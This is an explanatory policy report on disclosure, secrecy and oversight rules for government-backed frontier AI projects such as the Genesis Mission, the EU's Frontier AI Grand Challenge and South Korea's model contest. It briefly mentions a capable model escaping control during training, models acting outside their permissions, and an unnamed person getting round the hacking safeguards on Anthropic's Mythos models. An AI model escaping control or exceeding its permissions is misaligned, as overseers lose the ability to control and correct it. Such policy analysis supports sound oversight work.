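# Disclosure and oversight rules for government-backed frontier AI development

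## What a government-backed frontier AI project is, and what its rules must achieve

A government-backed frontier AI project is a joint effort by a government and companies, laboratories or allied states to build frontier AI models with public support. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The support can include cash, time on public supercomputers, scientific data, secure sites and staff.

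A government-backed frontier AI project needs rules on disclosure (what it keeps secret, what it reports and to whom) and on oversight (who may check the reports and who may act on them). A private developer decides most of this for itself. When a state funds the project, legislators have to approve the money and ministers have to account for it, while security services would prefer that fewer people know about the project.

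### What governments have started

The US Genesis Mission, the best-known programme in this field, does not fit the definition because the models listed in its founding order are "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained on data from one science. President Trump launched the programme by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

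Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by 22 July 2026, when the White House announced 278 projects chosen from over 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the Defense Department alone expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. By November the portfolio had grown to 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Industry had pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help, and about 70 organisations had joined the Genesis Mission's consortium, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But Congress had not passed the mission's 2027 funding. Both chambers had turned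 down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at roughly $468 million.

The money pays for scientific research. In October 2026 the department gave $159 million to 12 second-phase projects, and ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists among them a digital twin of a fusion device and an automated assistant for tuning a rare-isotope separator. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people overlook that it is AI "for science, for engineering". The mission's arrangements still bear on frontier projects because it brings AI companies and national laboratories onto one platform. One of its 33 research challenges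 is also to speed up the design of weapons components, so a programme like this can involve state secrets long before it trains a frontier model.

In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). On 19 June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages and be open for anyone to use. The public contribution is up to 2.5 percent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, for one year, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Domyn has previously developed models with 263 and 355 billion parameters.

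EUROPA's 400 billion parameters may not put it at the frontier, since a model's size indicates rather little about its capability. In South Korea's national competition, SK Telecom entered a model with 519 billion parameters, which the company says is the largest domestic model, but a smaller model from LG AI Research got the highest scores in the first round, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

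The South Korean project began in June 2025 with the aim of reaching at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The state lends processors to competing teams and eliminates some of the teams at each stage. Three remained in August 2026, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, with about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors available for the second half of the year. An official put the rental value at about 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won in total (Ahn, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). The startup Motif was eliminated in August, although its model had the best benchmark result of any from outside the United States and China and ranked tenth in the world on one index (The Korea Times, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).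 The ministry had given more weight to practical use.

The same ministry is now planning a rival to this project. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported that the government expects to name two finalists for the existing project in February 2027 and to open a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.1 billion at 1,500 won to the dollar). Lee also reported that it is unclear how the government will divide the work between the two. According to Nam, the ministry told reporters in September that it had not decided to end the first project or to set up a special company for the second.

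France, Germany and the European Commission announced a third kind of venture, the Frontier AI Initiative. It was to become the best-funded public-private non-profit laboratory of its kind in the world. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, welcomed the plan in its *Frontier AI initiative* and expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026. By July, the OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) described the project more modestly, as a way to coordinate research, safety testing and computing across Europe, and did not mention the initiative having its own laboratory.

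On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris with the Commission's support. It too is a public-private non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* does not connect it to the earlier plan, so it is unclear whether the new laboratory replaces that plan. The French presidency values the first phase at over €1 billion in resources, much of it in kind. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German computing firm Schwarz Digits, account for €800 million over five years. The seven states are considering 100 million processor-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously. The laboratory should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

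The laboratory's programme lies partly outside the definition of a frontier project. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, its founders want to go beyond today's language models and develop models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science. They promise open science but also hope to spin off companies, and Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes the purpose of the whole collaboration as creating new startups. The founders have not yet said under what licences the laboratory will release results or models, so seven governments have announced it without settling its most basic disclosure rule.

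Other public schemes pay for things that support frontier work rather than for the work itself. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is running a €125 million contest called Next Frontier AI. Up to ten teams receive up to €3 million each, and at most three reach the final stage, where each can receive up to €15.5 million. The contest's coordinator calls the sum only a first step towards billions in private investment, according to Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*. The EU is also seeking builders for up to seven very large data centres, or "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of EU and national money, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026). The gigafactories would rent computing power to others, who would build the models.

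EUROPA and the South Korean project are trying to build general-purpose models near the frontier, the new European laboratory plans broader frontier research, and Genesis applies AI to science. Cost gives some reason to doubt how close to the frontier the first two will get. CFG says the cost of developing a frontier model is growing 3.5 times a year, and cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one from 2027.

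### Proposals for a larger state role

Some people want governments to go much further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of intellectual work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out what safeguards a single project under direct US government control would need. She suggests that the government might gain this control without formally taking over any company. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel firms to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of scarce goods, and if the government took up most of the available computing power, private developers could not train large models. Lawyers dispute whether the act could be used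 this way. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants outright public ownership because he thinks private owners should not control something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts disagree about whether a single state-run project is likely, and she takes no position on whether it would be wise. The strongest argument for one is probably security. She cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A project without commercial rivals might also be under less pressure to release models early, an advantage that CFG claims for a European non-profit. However, a single project would concentrate the most valuable models in one organisation whose purpose is to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could harm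 national security more than leaving development to private companies. The case for a single project depends a good deal on whether the state would be more careful than the companies. The existing projects offer little evidence on that, since none of them controls a leading model.

The Manhattan Project comparison has critics. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points to the most obvious difference: the US government started the bomb programme, ran all of it and understood the science. The columnist Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, adds that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas those in the bomb programme were scientists, soldiers and officials. This difference matters for disclosure rules because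 the wartime state could decide from the first day who learned what. When a government joins an AI project today, the most valuable knowledge is already inside companies that have shareholders, other customers and commercial secrets.

### What the project holds, and who wants to know it

Four kinds of information cause most of the difficulty. The first is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards its developer put around it. A model with 400 billion weights, stored in a common format that uses two bytes for each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

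Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. An engineer can remember one and share it with a rival, who can then use it in every later model, and the leak can't be undone. A consortium such as EUROPA could publish its finished model's weights and still keep its training methods secret.

Evaluation results record what a model did in tests, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Overseers can hardly judge the danger without them, but an attacker can also learn from detailed results what the model is good for and which safeguards failed. Publishing results can also hurt companies. When South Korea eliminated Motif, the ministry withheld the teams' individual rankings from the public, which had supplied part of the money and some of the judges. The vice minister explained that itemised scores might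 unintentionally harm a company, as Ahn reported.

Incidents are events in which something went wrong or nearly did, such as a theft, misuse by staff, a failed safeguard, or a model acting outside its permissions. They can happen before a model is released. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could take a model that only the developer's staff use, and that a sufficiently capable model might escape control before its training ends. A project that reports only when it launches a product would report such events too late.

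Different people need this information for different reasons. Project leaders need to hear about a danger early enough to stop work, and the technical teams will usually know first. The government funding the project wants to know whether the money is producing anything and whether the result threatens the country. In Genesis, it has asked mainly about the first. The Energy Secretary's yearly report to the President must cover progress, users, partnerships and needs, but the Federal Register text lists no heading for security incidents or dangerous capabilities. Auditors need enough evidence to check whether a report is true, which may mean access to the model itself. Legislators need the information to decide on funding and laws and to explain those decisions to voters.

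Each partner wants to learn what the others know while giving away as little as possible. Two companies in the same project may be competing for the same customers. An allied government may contribute money and sites but have its own trade or intelligence interests. The public pays for the project and bears part of its risks, so it has some claim to know what those risks are, though not to working instructions for causing them.

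### The central conflict

All this scrutiny requires people who have information to share it with people who do not. Each transfer creates another chance of leakage, which is protected information reaching unauthorised people through theft, disclosure or accident. Every rule about how people may share information also adds to the compliance burden, which is the money, staff time and delay involved in following the rules.

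Suppose testers find that a new model can break into an electricity company's network without help. The project's leaders need the finding within hours, with enough detail to decide whether to suspend the work. The responsible minister needs the conclusion and the leaders' plan. An auditor who doubts the finding, or doubts that the leaders have fixed the problem, needs the test records and perhaps a session with the model. A legislative committee needs to know that a serious finding occurred and whether the law or the budget should change, but it doesn't need the details of the attack. The allied government will want to protect its own grid. The public may need a warning, but an early one could alert attackers before the electricity company has fixed the weakness. These groups therefore need different amounts of detail about the same event, and the records that are best for checking the finding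 would also be the most useful to anyone who stole them.

Governments have established tools for limiting who sees the more detailed accounts. Classification is a government marking that legally restricts who may see information, with penalties for disclosure. A clearance is a government's finding that a person may be given classified information, though under the need-to-know rule she still sees only what her task requires. These tools can hinder scrutiny and slow development. An auditor may have to wait for a clearance before she can start work, and an engineer who may not discuss a fault with the team next door may take longer to find it. Secrecy can also lead to leaks, when employees who see a danger and have no lawful way to report it go to a newspaper.

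Rules can ease the trade-off between openness and safety by changing what information is shared. An auditor who examines a model on the project's premises learns about as much as one who receives a copy of the weights, and no second copy is made. A committee can receive a finding without the method behind it. The rules should give each decision-maker the least information that will support a sound decision, soon enough to act on it, and let someone independent check that the information is true. A numerical example makes it easier to work out how much a rule reduces leakage and how much staff time it takes.

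### The example project

The example project is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. In it, a government builds frontier models with three companies, two national laboratories and one allied government, and keeps the weights secret. The project falls somewhere between the ventures governments have started and the single state-run project some people propose.

| Feature of the example project (invented) | Illustrative value |
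|---|---|
| Spending | $4 billion a year |
| Partners of the lead government | three companies, two national laboratories, one allied government |
| Staff | 1,500 |
| Staff with access to research code | 600 (40 percent) |
| Staff with access to weights | 60 (4 percent), all of them among the 600 |
| Effective compute of the largest training run | grows tenfold a year |

The project spends about $2.7 million per staff member, far more than salaries would require, because most of the money goes on computing. The 600 people with access to research code could give away important methods, because the code contains the algorithmic secrets, while 60 people could copy the model itself. The other 900 have neither kind of access, though some will see evaluation results or hear of incidents.

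Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, a training run of the same size counts as twice as large. Tenfold growth in a year could come from using four times the computation and methods that are two and a half times as efficient. At a steady pace, effective compute would double about every 3.6 months, so a model assessed for safety in January would have less than a third of the effective compute of the newest model in July.

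The 1,500 people include no outsiders. Giving a six-person audit team full access to the weights would increase the number of people who could copy them by a tenth, and adding inspectors from the allied government would increase it further.

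## Choosing the legal form and the agreements between partners

The agreements the partners have signed determine whether an auditor or an allied inspector may enter the example project. Some AI laws bind every large developer, whether or not it receives public money, but most other duties to open records, share results or answer to a funder come from the legal instrument the government uses to provide its support.

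Suppose one of the companies tests a new model and writes a report on a dangerous capability. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, meaning documents the agency created or obtained and now controls. If the company did the work under a grant and kept the report in its own files, an outsider generally can't request it. If the company sends a copy to the funding department, that copy becomes an agency record, though the department may withhold trade secrets and classified material. If staff at a government-owned laboratory write the same report, the government will probably own it from the start.

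### What each instrument requires

A procurement contract buys something for the government's own use, while a grant supports work that serves a wider public purpose. An "other transaction" is a US agreement that is neither of these. Congress allows it so that agencies can work with companies that won't accept the ordinary contracting rules. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a national laboratory provides staff, equipment or facilities for a shared project but cannot pay the partner. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are government-owned and contractor-run, meaning that the government owns the site and hires a company or university to manage it. An EU joint undertaking is a public body that the EU creates with member states and often with industry. A prize competition rewards whoever meets its published conditions.

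The table gives the usual position under US law, except in the row on joint undertakings. The row on other transactions follows the Defense Department's statute. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body.

| Instrument | Who may inspect records | Who owns the results | Reach of freedom-of-information law | Sanction for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | The agency and GAO, with fewer rights over commercial products | The contractor keeps what it developed with its own money; the government gets broad rights in what it paid for | Copies the agency holds; trade secrets exempt | Termination, damages, a ban on new contracts |
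| Grant | The agency, its inspector general and GAO | The recipient, with a licence for the government | Rarely reaches files that stay with the recipient | Withheld payments, repayment, termination |
| Other transaction | Whoever the agreement names; GAO in most agreements above $5 million | Negotiable | Confidential proposals, business plans and technical information exempt for five years | Whatever the agreement provides |
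| Cooperative research agreement | No general right over the partner's books | Negotiable; the government keeps a licence to laboratory inventions | The partner's trade secrets exempt; the laboratory may withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years | Withdrawal of the laboratory's help |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The department, its inspector general and GAO | The government owns most records; the operator can often claim patents | Records the government owns, even in the operator's files | Lower fees, fines for security breaches, loss of the contract |
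| EU joint undertaking | The undertaking, the Commission, the European Court of Auditors and the anti-fraud office | Usually the funded partner | Documents the undertaking holds, with exceptions for security and commercial interests | Recovery of money, exclusion from EU funding |
| Prize competition | Whoever the contest rules name | The entrant, unless it agrees otherwise in writing | Entries the agency holds; trade secrets exempt | Disqualification, loss of the prize |

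The other transaction gives the partners the most freedom, so it is the riskiest form to draft carelessly. It includes a duty to report a stolen model only if someone writes one in. GAO's right of access doesn't cover a partner that had no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year, so an AI company with little federal business could be exempt.

Most of these inspection rights exist to trace public money. An inspector general's right to read a grantee's invoices doesn't include permission to test its model. Under a cooperative research agreement, the laboratory pays the partner nothing, so there is little money to trace, even though the partner may be running its newest model on the laboratory's machines. The funder of a prize has the weakest claim to see how the work was done, because it pays for a result. A project that wants safety inspections has to write them into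 the agreement, whichever legal instrument it chooses.

A joint undertaking takes longer to set up but leaves a better public record. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) explains that the EU can create such a body only through a Council regulation under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty. EuroHPC, the supercomputing body behind the Grand Challenge, therefore needed new legislation before it could support the gigafactories. The Commission proposed the change in July 2025, and EuroHPC JU (2026) reported its adoption the following February. Anyone can read the mandate, and the European Parliament gives an opinion on it. But the Commission carried out no impact assessment for the amendment, arguing that the change was narrow. One article in the proposal would open the supercomputers to security as well as civilian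 uses, which could bring secret work onto machines shared by scientists and companies from across Europe.

Member states also have a say in what the body does. According to EuroHPC JU, a government must commit its support for a gigafactory before the call opens, and the Governing Board later approves the selection. A government with a seat on that board routinely learns about the programme. An allied government that only contributes money to a US project has no such seat unless it negotiates one.

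### The terms of the Genesis Mission order

The Genesis Mission uses several kinds of agreement. Section 5 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the Energy Secretary to work with outside partners through cooperative research agreements, partnerships for the use of laboratory facilities, "or other appropriate arrangements". The Secretary must develop standard versions of these, including agreements on using data and sharing models. Standard forms help oversight because a committee that has read one knows roughly what most partners have promised. They also make it harder for a large company to negotiate its way out of its duties.

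The Secretary must also set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and the commercial use of whatever the mission produces, including "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". If a company's AI agent makes a discovery on a government supercomputer with a laboratory's data, three parties have some claim to it. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be the inventor on a patent. A discovery without a human inventor may therefore get no patent, and the partners could protect its commercial value only by keeping it secret. Unless the policy deals with this, the partners could have a reason to publish less, which would work against the programme's aim of speeding up science.

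The order requires "uniform and stringent" security rules for outsiders who use the mission's data, models and computers, and they must comply with the laws on classification, privacy and exports. It also calls for the highest standards of vetting. These requirements all concern access. The order doesn't require partners to report breaches or undergo audits, and it sets no penalty for those that fall short. Individual agreements may include such terms, but the order doesn't require them to.

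The order gave the Secretary 270 days to try to demonstrate a working version of the platform but set no date for the partnership rules, which suggests that the platform took priority. Morrison Foerster's client guide, *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, advises companies to track the department's standard agreements as they appear, because later guidance will determine who can take part and what they must do to comply.

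The Secretary's yearly report goes to the President through his science adviser and the budget director, and the first was due by 24 November 2026. The order doesn't require the Secretary to send the report to Congress or publish it. A citizen or partner company couldn't sue under the order to obtain the report or the missing policies, because section 7 rules out any right enforceable against the government. Congress could fix this by writing the same duties into a statute. Until then, a later president could remove them by signing a new order.

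### The conditions of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU's competition set its most important disclosure rule before anyone applied. The winner must follow open-science principles, including open weights and an open architecture, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), an announcement from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. The model must also have a modular design, such as one that uses only part of the network for each input, and comply with the EU's AI Act.

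Applicants had to be industrial companies established in the EU and under EU control. Universities could join, but a private company had to lead. Applicants also needed experience building models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in every official EU language. The *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* from DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology firms, adds a commitment to broad community access to the models. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) names public authorities, scientists and businesses as the intended users.

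These announcements are much less clear about what happens between the award and the release. They give no milestones for the year of computing time and don't specify who will own the model or what happens if the winner breaks a condition. Cineca's notice refers applicants to a separate guide. Domyn and its partners will presumably own the model and license it to everyone else. They would then be free to sell improved versions later, unless their agreement with the EU also covers successor models.

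Milestones let a funder stop paying partway through a project. According to SPRIND, a jury in the German contest described earlier decides after each stage which teams stay funded. South Korea's ministry eliminates teams in a similar way. A team that wants the next payment has a strong reason to hand over its test results. With a single winner and a single year, the EU has less to bargain with once the machines are running.

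The duty to publish could also conflict with safety. If EUROPA's developers found shortly before release that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the competition's terms would still press them to publish, and nobody can recall published weights. The announcements list no exception for this. The AI Act partly fills the gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even when they release the weights openly. A funding agreement could do better by specifying who may delay a release, on what evidence and for how long.

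The EU has used a less strict version of the rule before. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* describes the earlier Large AI Grand Challenge, in which five start-ups won support. They could either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings, so a company could meet the requirement by publishing a paper without releasing its model.

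Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has promised more than the published conditions require. CNA's *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* reported in June 2026 that he said the model would be fully open-source and reproducible. Outsiders need a model's training methods and data as well as its weights to reproduce it, so he would also be giving away the consortium's algorithmic secrets. Domyn also plans to collect data from governments and other institutions, which may not want it published.

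CNA also reported that Domyn's backers include G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and that Domyn declined to disclose details of its funding. An outside investor doesn't necessarily control a company, and the Commission evidently accepted the consortium's eligibility. But the public can't check how the condition on EU control was applied without knowing the size of G42's stake or its voting rights.

### Sharing between rival companies

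Partners in a joint project hold back what they think their rivals would use against them. This can change a project's purpose, as it did at Sematech, a consortium that fourteen US chipmakers, including Intel and IBM, founded in 1987 when they were losing market share to Japanese competitors. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, and the members sent engineers to a shared plant in Austin, Texas.

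Sematech's original plan was for its members to develop manufacturing processes together, but they didn't want to bring their best methods into a building full of their competitors' engineers. Sematech moved towards helping the firms that supplied equipment to all its members, which meant testing machines, agreeing on standards and telling suppliers what the industry would need. The members could speak freely about those subjects.

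The 1987 law that authorised the grants also exempted from the Freedom of Information Act any information the government obtained from Sematech in confidence. This gave the members more certainty than an ordinary grant would have, but the public could see less of a programme it was half funding.

Sematech's results are hard to judge. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership led companies to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, which would make sense if sharing had reduced duplicated work. American chipmakers recovered in the early 1990s, but so much else changed in those years that Sematech's contribution is uncertain. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, and federal funding ended in 1996.

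For a frontier AI project, the equivalent of shared equipment would be safety tests, security tools and methods for detecting theft. The three companies in the example project could develop these together without sharing their training methods. The parallel is imperfect because a chipmaker could test a new machine without explaining its own process, but someone testing a model sometimes needs to know how it was trained to understand why it fails.

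Keeping each company's methods separate also limits leaks. If all 600 people with code access can read everything, one dishonest engineer could take the secrets of three companies. That engineer could take only one company's secrets if each company's code is open to just 200 of them. But fewer people could then spot a fault or reuse a good idea. As a compromise, each company could submit its methods to a small government team, which would combine the results and return only what each company needs.

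The companies also need to be careful about competition law. Research ventures remain subject to antitrust law under the US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, but courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. The government then publishes the partners' names and the venture's general aims, so even a secretive project must reveal its existence to get this protection. The protection doesn't cover exchanging price, sales or cost figures that the research doesn't require.

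In the EU, a 2023 regulation exempts many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent. It generally requires that all partners have full access to the final results, so an agreement that kept each company's findings from the others might lose the exemption.

### Foreign owners and foreign staff

Some partners may have foreign shareholders. Under US industrial security rules, a company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't do classified work until the government accepts a plan to limit the foreign owner's power. In one of the stricter arrangements, US citizens with security clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. AI companies raise money often, so an ownership check done at signing can soon be out of date.

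Foreign staff raise a separate problem because US export rules have long treated showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rules exempt permanent residents and refugees. They also exempt published information, so they restrict an open-weight project far less than a secret one.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended the idea to the use of a finished model. Its letter to the AI company Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had found a way around the safeguards that stopped users from exploiting the models' hacking abilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports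 that the warning about this flaw came from a researcher at Amazon and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive.

Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice and switched the models off for everyone, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reported. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, ending an 18-day episode, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

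The letter's legal basis is disputable. The Mondaq article traces it to two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence, and calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Reddie similarly argues that export rules deal with things that cross a border, but the weights stayed in the United States while customers abroad used the model over the internet. The questions about the government's powers remain open because it withdrew the restrictions so quickly.

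The example project could face the same problem on a larger scale. If, for example, 30 percent of its staff at every level of access were foreign nationals without an exemption, a similar letter would shut out 180 of the 600 people who work on the code and 18 of the 60 who can reach the weights, probably on the same day. It would also shut out everyone the allied government had sent. Some of those people might be running the safety tests, so the model could become less safe while the restriction lasted.

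Anthropic also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. In a joint project the government is a partner as well as a regulator, so the companies can reasonably ask it to promise written reasons, even if only cleared staff may read them. They can also ask it to settle export licences for named people before work starts. Such promises couldn't stop a minister from acting in an emergency, but they would make a total shutdown less likely.

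### Sharing with an allied state

Governments that exchange secrets usually sign a general security agreement first. Each state promises to protect the other's classified information roughly as well as it protects its own, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it to a third country without consent. The agreement doesn't entitle an ally to any particular information or replace an export licence, and it generally doesn't cover a company's unclassified trade secrets. An AI project shared with an ally therefore needs its own agreement in addition to the general one.

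In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much larger version of this arrangement, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. They would start with a pilot model and decide after each generation whether to pay for the next. If the project went well, chipmakers could sell their most advanced chips to it first, or even exclusively, and private developers would have to join it or build smaller models.

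Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoidance of hostile rivalry and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he doesn't claim they settle the debate. He argues for including allies partly on practical grounds. They can share a cost that may reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and several make things the United States needs, such as advanced chips from Taiwan and the Dutch machines that produce them.

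He also thinks allies would make the project more careful. Partners want evidence before they agree to a training run, and one leader can less easily make a reckless decision in secret when the project has to inform several governments. The project could share some of the resulting risk assessments with rival states, with the sensitive parts removed, to reassure them that no surprise attack is coming.

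Belfield's view of who would make decisions weakens this argument. He considers unanimity, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, but expects the United States to reject all three because they could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the United States would decide, with its partners "notified or consulted". He compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that allies helped pay for while the United States kept first access to its most advanced features. Partners could still object and, as a last resort, leave.

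An ally's threat to leave would be weak, because by then its money would be in American data centres and its best engineers would be working there. Belfield himself doubts that East Asian allies could defy a country they rely on for their defence. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but, as he notes, had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb afterwards. Britain had a written agreement with the United States, signed at Quebec in 1943, but three years later Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. Many of its members hadn't known the agreement existed. An ally joining an AI project would be wise to ask for terms that the legislature has seen and approved.

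The main American objection is the risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. To address this risk, Belfield suggests placing the computers in the United States, where its security agencies can protect them. He also notes that several of the other atomic spies were American, so excluding allies would have removed only part of the danger. The United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with a few close partners, which suggests that the risk is manageable if few people have access.

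Belfield allows for two ways of giving allies the finished model: remote use, or transfer of the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Remote use is much safer for a secret project because it creates no new copies. But it leaves the ally dependent on the lead government, which could cut off access in an afternoon, as the June letter showed. A compromise would be to guarantee the ally a fixed amount of remote use and notice before any cutoff, with an exception for emergencies.

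### A clause checklist for the example project

If the example project used US instruments, it would need more than one. Its two laboratories already work under operating contracts, the companies would probably prefer other transaction agreements, and the allied government needs an agreement between states. A master agreement signed by every partner can set common duties and take priority over the other documents where they conflict, as far as the law allows. The companies will probably resist the inspection and release clauses most, and the government will have the most leverage before its first payment. The amounts and periods in the table are illustrative.

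| Clause | Term for the example project |
|---|---|
| Records | Every partner keeps test, security and access records for seven years, and the agreement states which of them the government owns |
| Inspection | Inspectors may examine safety and security as well as spending, and may test models on the partner's premises |
| Ownership | Each company keeps what it brought; the agreement names the owner of jointly trained weights and of discoveries made by AI agents |
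| Release | Weights stay secret; only the project's board may publish them or transfer them to a partner |
| Freedom of information | Partners mark trade secrets when they submit a document and explain each marking; summaries of safety findings carry no such marking |
| Barriers between companies | Each company's code is open to no more than 200 named people |
| Competition law | The partners notify the competition authorities within 90 days and exchange no prices or sales figures |
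| Foreign ownership | A company reports any new foreign stake of 5 percent or more within 10 days |
| Foreign nationals | The government settles export licences for named staff before work starts and gives written reasons for any later restriction |
| Allied government | The ally gets remote use of the models, a seat on the board and 90 days' notice of any cut in access, except in an emergency |
| Payment | The government pays in quarterly stages and may withhold the next payment if required records are missing |
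| Breach | Penalties rise from a correction deadline to suspended access, repayment and removal from the project |
| Exit | A departing partner returns or destroys shared material, and its duties of secrecy and record-keeping continue |

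## Deciding what is secret, from whom and for how long

The example project's master agreement keeps the weights secret, but staff will also write thousands of test reports, budgets, incident logs and research notes. They will mark each document using a classification guide, which lists the project's kinds of information and gives each kind a marking, a reason for the marking and an expiry date.

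In US practice, a senior official decides once that a kind of information is secret, and everyone else copies that decision onto new documents. Federal agencies counted fewer than 60,000 original decisions in fiscal 2017 and about 50 million copied ones. If a classification guide lists "training methods: Secret", an engineer will put that marking on whatever she writes about training, so one careless entry can keep a large amount of information secret.

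### Writing the guide

The drafters start with a list of items, each narrow enough for the same secrecy rule to apply to all of it. "Evaluation results" is too broad, because the test report in the earlier electricity-network example contains at least three items: the fact that the model broke in, the steps it took and the weakness it used.

For each item, the drafters write down who would use it if it leaked, what they would use it for, and how long they would otherwise need to find it themselves. A criminal group that obtained the steps of a successful attack could repeat them within days, while a group that learned only of the success would know just that the attack is possible.

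The drafters then write down what harm could result if overseers or safety researchers didn't have the item. US classifiers don't have to consider this harm when they mark a document, although in exceptional cases an official may later weigh the public interest when deciding whether to declassify it. Drafters should consider it at the start because if one company's safeguard failed in the test and a second company never hears about it, the second may go on relying on the same safeguard.

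Once they have written down both harms, the drafters choose the lowest marking that would prevent the leak they described. They also set a date or, better, an event that ends the secrecy. "Until the electricity company has repaired its network" is more useful than "ten years". They name someone outside the team to hear appeals and give that person a deadline.

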